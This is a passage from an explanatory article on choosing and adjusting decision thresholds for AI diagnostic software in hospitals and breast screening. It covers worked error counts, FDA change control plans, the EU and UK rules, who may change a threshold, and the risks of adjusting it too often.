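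The middle range can be large. In the bell-curve model used earlier, suppose a hospital allows 2% of sick patients below the lower limit and 1% of well patients above the upper one. That puts the limits at about −0.05 and 2.33. Among 10,000 patients, 100 of them sick, the result is:

| | Sick | Well |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared automatically | 2 | 4,737 |
| Sent to a person | 61 | 5,064 |
| Flagged automatically | 37 | 99 |

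The single threshold of 1 missed 16 sick patients and raised 1,655 alerts. The two limits wrongly clear only two sick patients, but people have to review 5,125 cases and will miss some of the 61 sick patients among them. Kim and colleagues found that radiologists also struggled with cases in the middle range.

The model's confident errors never reach this review. If 20 of the 100 sick patients had a new form of the disease that the model scores as healthy, the system would clear about ten of them without anyone looking, and the total number of sick patients cleared would rise from two to 11. An irrelevant mark that added 1 to the scores of a tenth of the well patients would raise automatic false alarms from 99 to about 180.

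If people checked a random 5% of cleared cases, they would review about 240 patients, including, on average, fewer than one of the 11 who are sick. A hospital therefore still needs the tests for unfamiliar disease and irrelevant features described earlier, and it should be slower to approve automatic clearance than an extra alert.

People and software can also miss the same cases. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) models joint reading in mammography, using the correlation between the software's scores and the radiologists' scores as an input. In its data, where the software was much more accurate than the radiologists, joint reading did better than the radiologists alone but worse than the software alone. When the two are similarly accurate, joint reading can do better than either alone.

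### What regulators allow

In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, to approve changes to a device in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how. The plan lists the intended changes, the methods and acceptance criteria for testing them, and their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

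None of the guidance's worked examples involves a change of threshold alone. The closest is a patient monitor whose manufacturer retrains the model to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity stays within a preset margin of the original. A new threshold also changes sensitivity and specificity, so it could significantly affect safety, which is the usual test for whether a change needs a new submission. A manufacturer that expects to adjust thresholds would be wise to include those changes in the plan. Otherwise it has to assess each one under the ordinary rules, using guidance such as FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017).

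A plan can allow different settings at different sites if it explains which local conditions justify them and how often they will change. The FDA expects manufacturers to tell users about changes that affect them, and asks whether there is a plan for returning to an earlier version. If a change fails its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the device as it was. A plan may also no longer cover a change if the manufacturer tests it differently. In one FDA example, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software as planned but needs a new submission because it has to judge the software against a different reference standard.

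*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan. Fibresolve, for example, which helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, was retrained under its plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the retrained version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity and do no worse than the previous version in subgroups.

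The European Union has two overlapping sets of rules. Under its Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers manage changes through their quality systems, overseen by notified bodies, which certify devices. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", unless the manufacturer defined the change in advance and documented it in the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be, and that the device rules have no directly equivalent concept. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to medical devices only from August 2027.

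The British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), published guiding principles for change plans with its American and Canadian counterparts in 2023. Under these principles, manufacturers should define planned changes clearly and be able to verify them. The principles are advice and don't authorise any particular change. The national breast screening programme requires two human readers, so using an AI as the second reader would require a change to the programme's guidelines as well as an acceptable device.

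### Who may change the threshold

Whether a hospital can change the threshold itself depends on how the manufacturer supplied the product. If the instructions allow a range of thresholds, the hospital can choose one within it and is responsible for choosing well. If the threshold is fixed, the hospital should ask the manufacturer to change it. A European hospital that alters a device so that it may no longer meet the rules can take on the manufacturer's legal duties under Article 16 of the Medical Device Regulation. Article 25 of the AI Act has a similar provision for substantial modifications.

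Hospitals can also change a threshold without modifying the device. If a device raises alerts at a score of 10 and the hospital's record system hides alerts with scores below 20, the working threshold is 20. This causes the same misses as changing the threshold in the device and needs the same approval, even though staff may see it as a display setting.

The manufacturer knows the model and can compare sites, while the hospital has the patients, the diagnoses and the dates when its equipment changed. The manufacturer should therefore propose the threshold or confirm that it is within the permitted range, and the hospital should decide whether the errors are acceptable locally. The approvers should include someone responsible for missed diagnoses, because a manager who sees only the workload will tend to favour a higher threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the workload immediately, but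 the cancers missed as a result may not appear for years.

Hospitals also need to tell the manufacturer when performance declines, because official reporting may miss it. According to *AEGIS*, the FDA's adverse event database can't capture gradual deterioration, which isn't a reportable event.

### How often to adjust

The London trial gives good reason to adjust thresholds locally. The original thresholds were based on images about eight years old, and waiting three years for complete cancer outcomes before correcting them would have made little sense. The gap of seven points or more between AI and human recall rates was far too large to be chance. Moving a threshold is also quicker than retraining a model and easier to reverse. The FDA made a broader case for local changes in a webinar on an earlier draft of its guidance, describing devices that could adapt to local conditions.

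One danger of frequent adjustment, though, is reacting to chance. In the service that screens 400 women a week, the recall rate varies by about 2.5 points either way even if nothing is wrong. If staff move the threshold each week to cancel out the previous week's deviation, each new rate includes that week's chance variation plus a correction for variation that has already passed. This increases the usual swing by a factor of √2, to about 3.5 points either way.

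Standards can also slip gradually. If each new threshold is allowed to lose up to two points of sensitivity compared with the last, five changes can lose ten points even though each passes its test. The FDA recommends comparing each modified device with both the original and the latest version, which would expose the accumulated loss. A target tied to local readers can also drift. If readers at one site start recalling fewer women, a rule that keeps the AI within two points of them will lead it to recall fewer women too.

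Frequent changes also make it harder to establish what went wrong and who was responsible. If 12 sites each changed their threshold four times a year, there would be 48 periods to evaluate, and 73 cancers spread across them would average about 1.5 per period. That is too few to measure the sensitivity of any single threshold, and a hospital and manufacturer that disagreed about a missed cancer would have little evidence to settle the matter.

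A programme should monitor its results often but change its threshold rarely. It should review the threshold when it installs a machine or updates its software, and when the recall rate moves further than chance can plausibly explain. After any change, it should keep the new threshold long enough to test it, unless results breach a safety limit. Service 2 in London would have qualified for another review because its AI recall rate was 10.0%, still more than three percentage points over the limit, and chance could explain only about one of those points.
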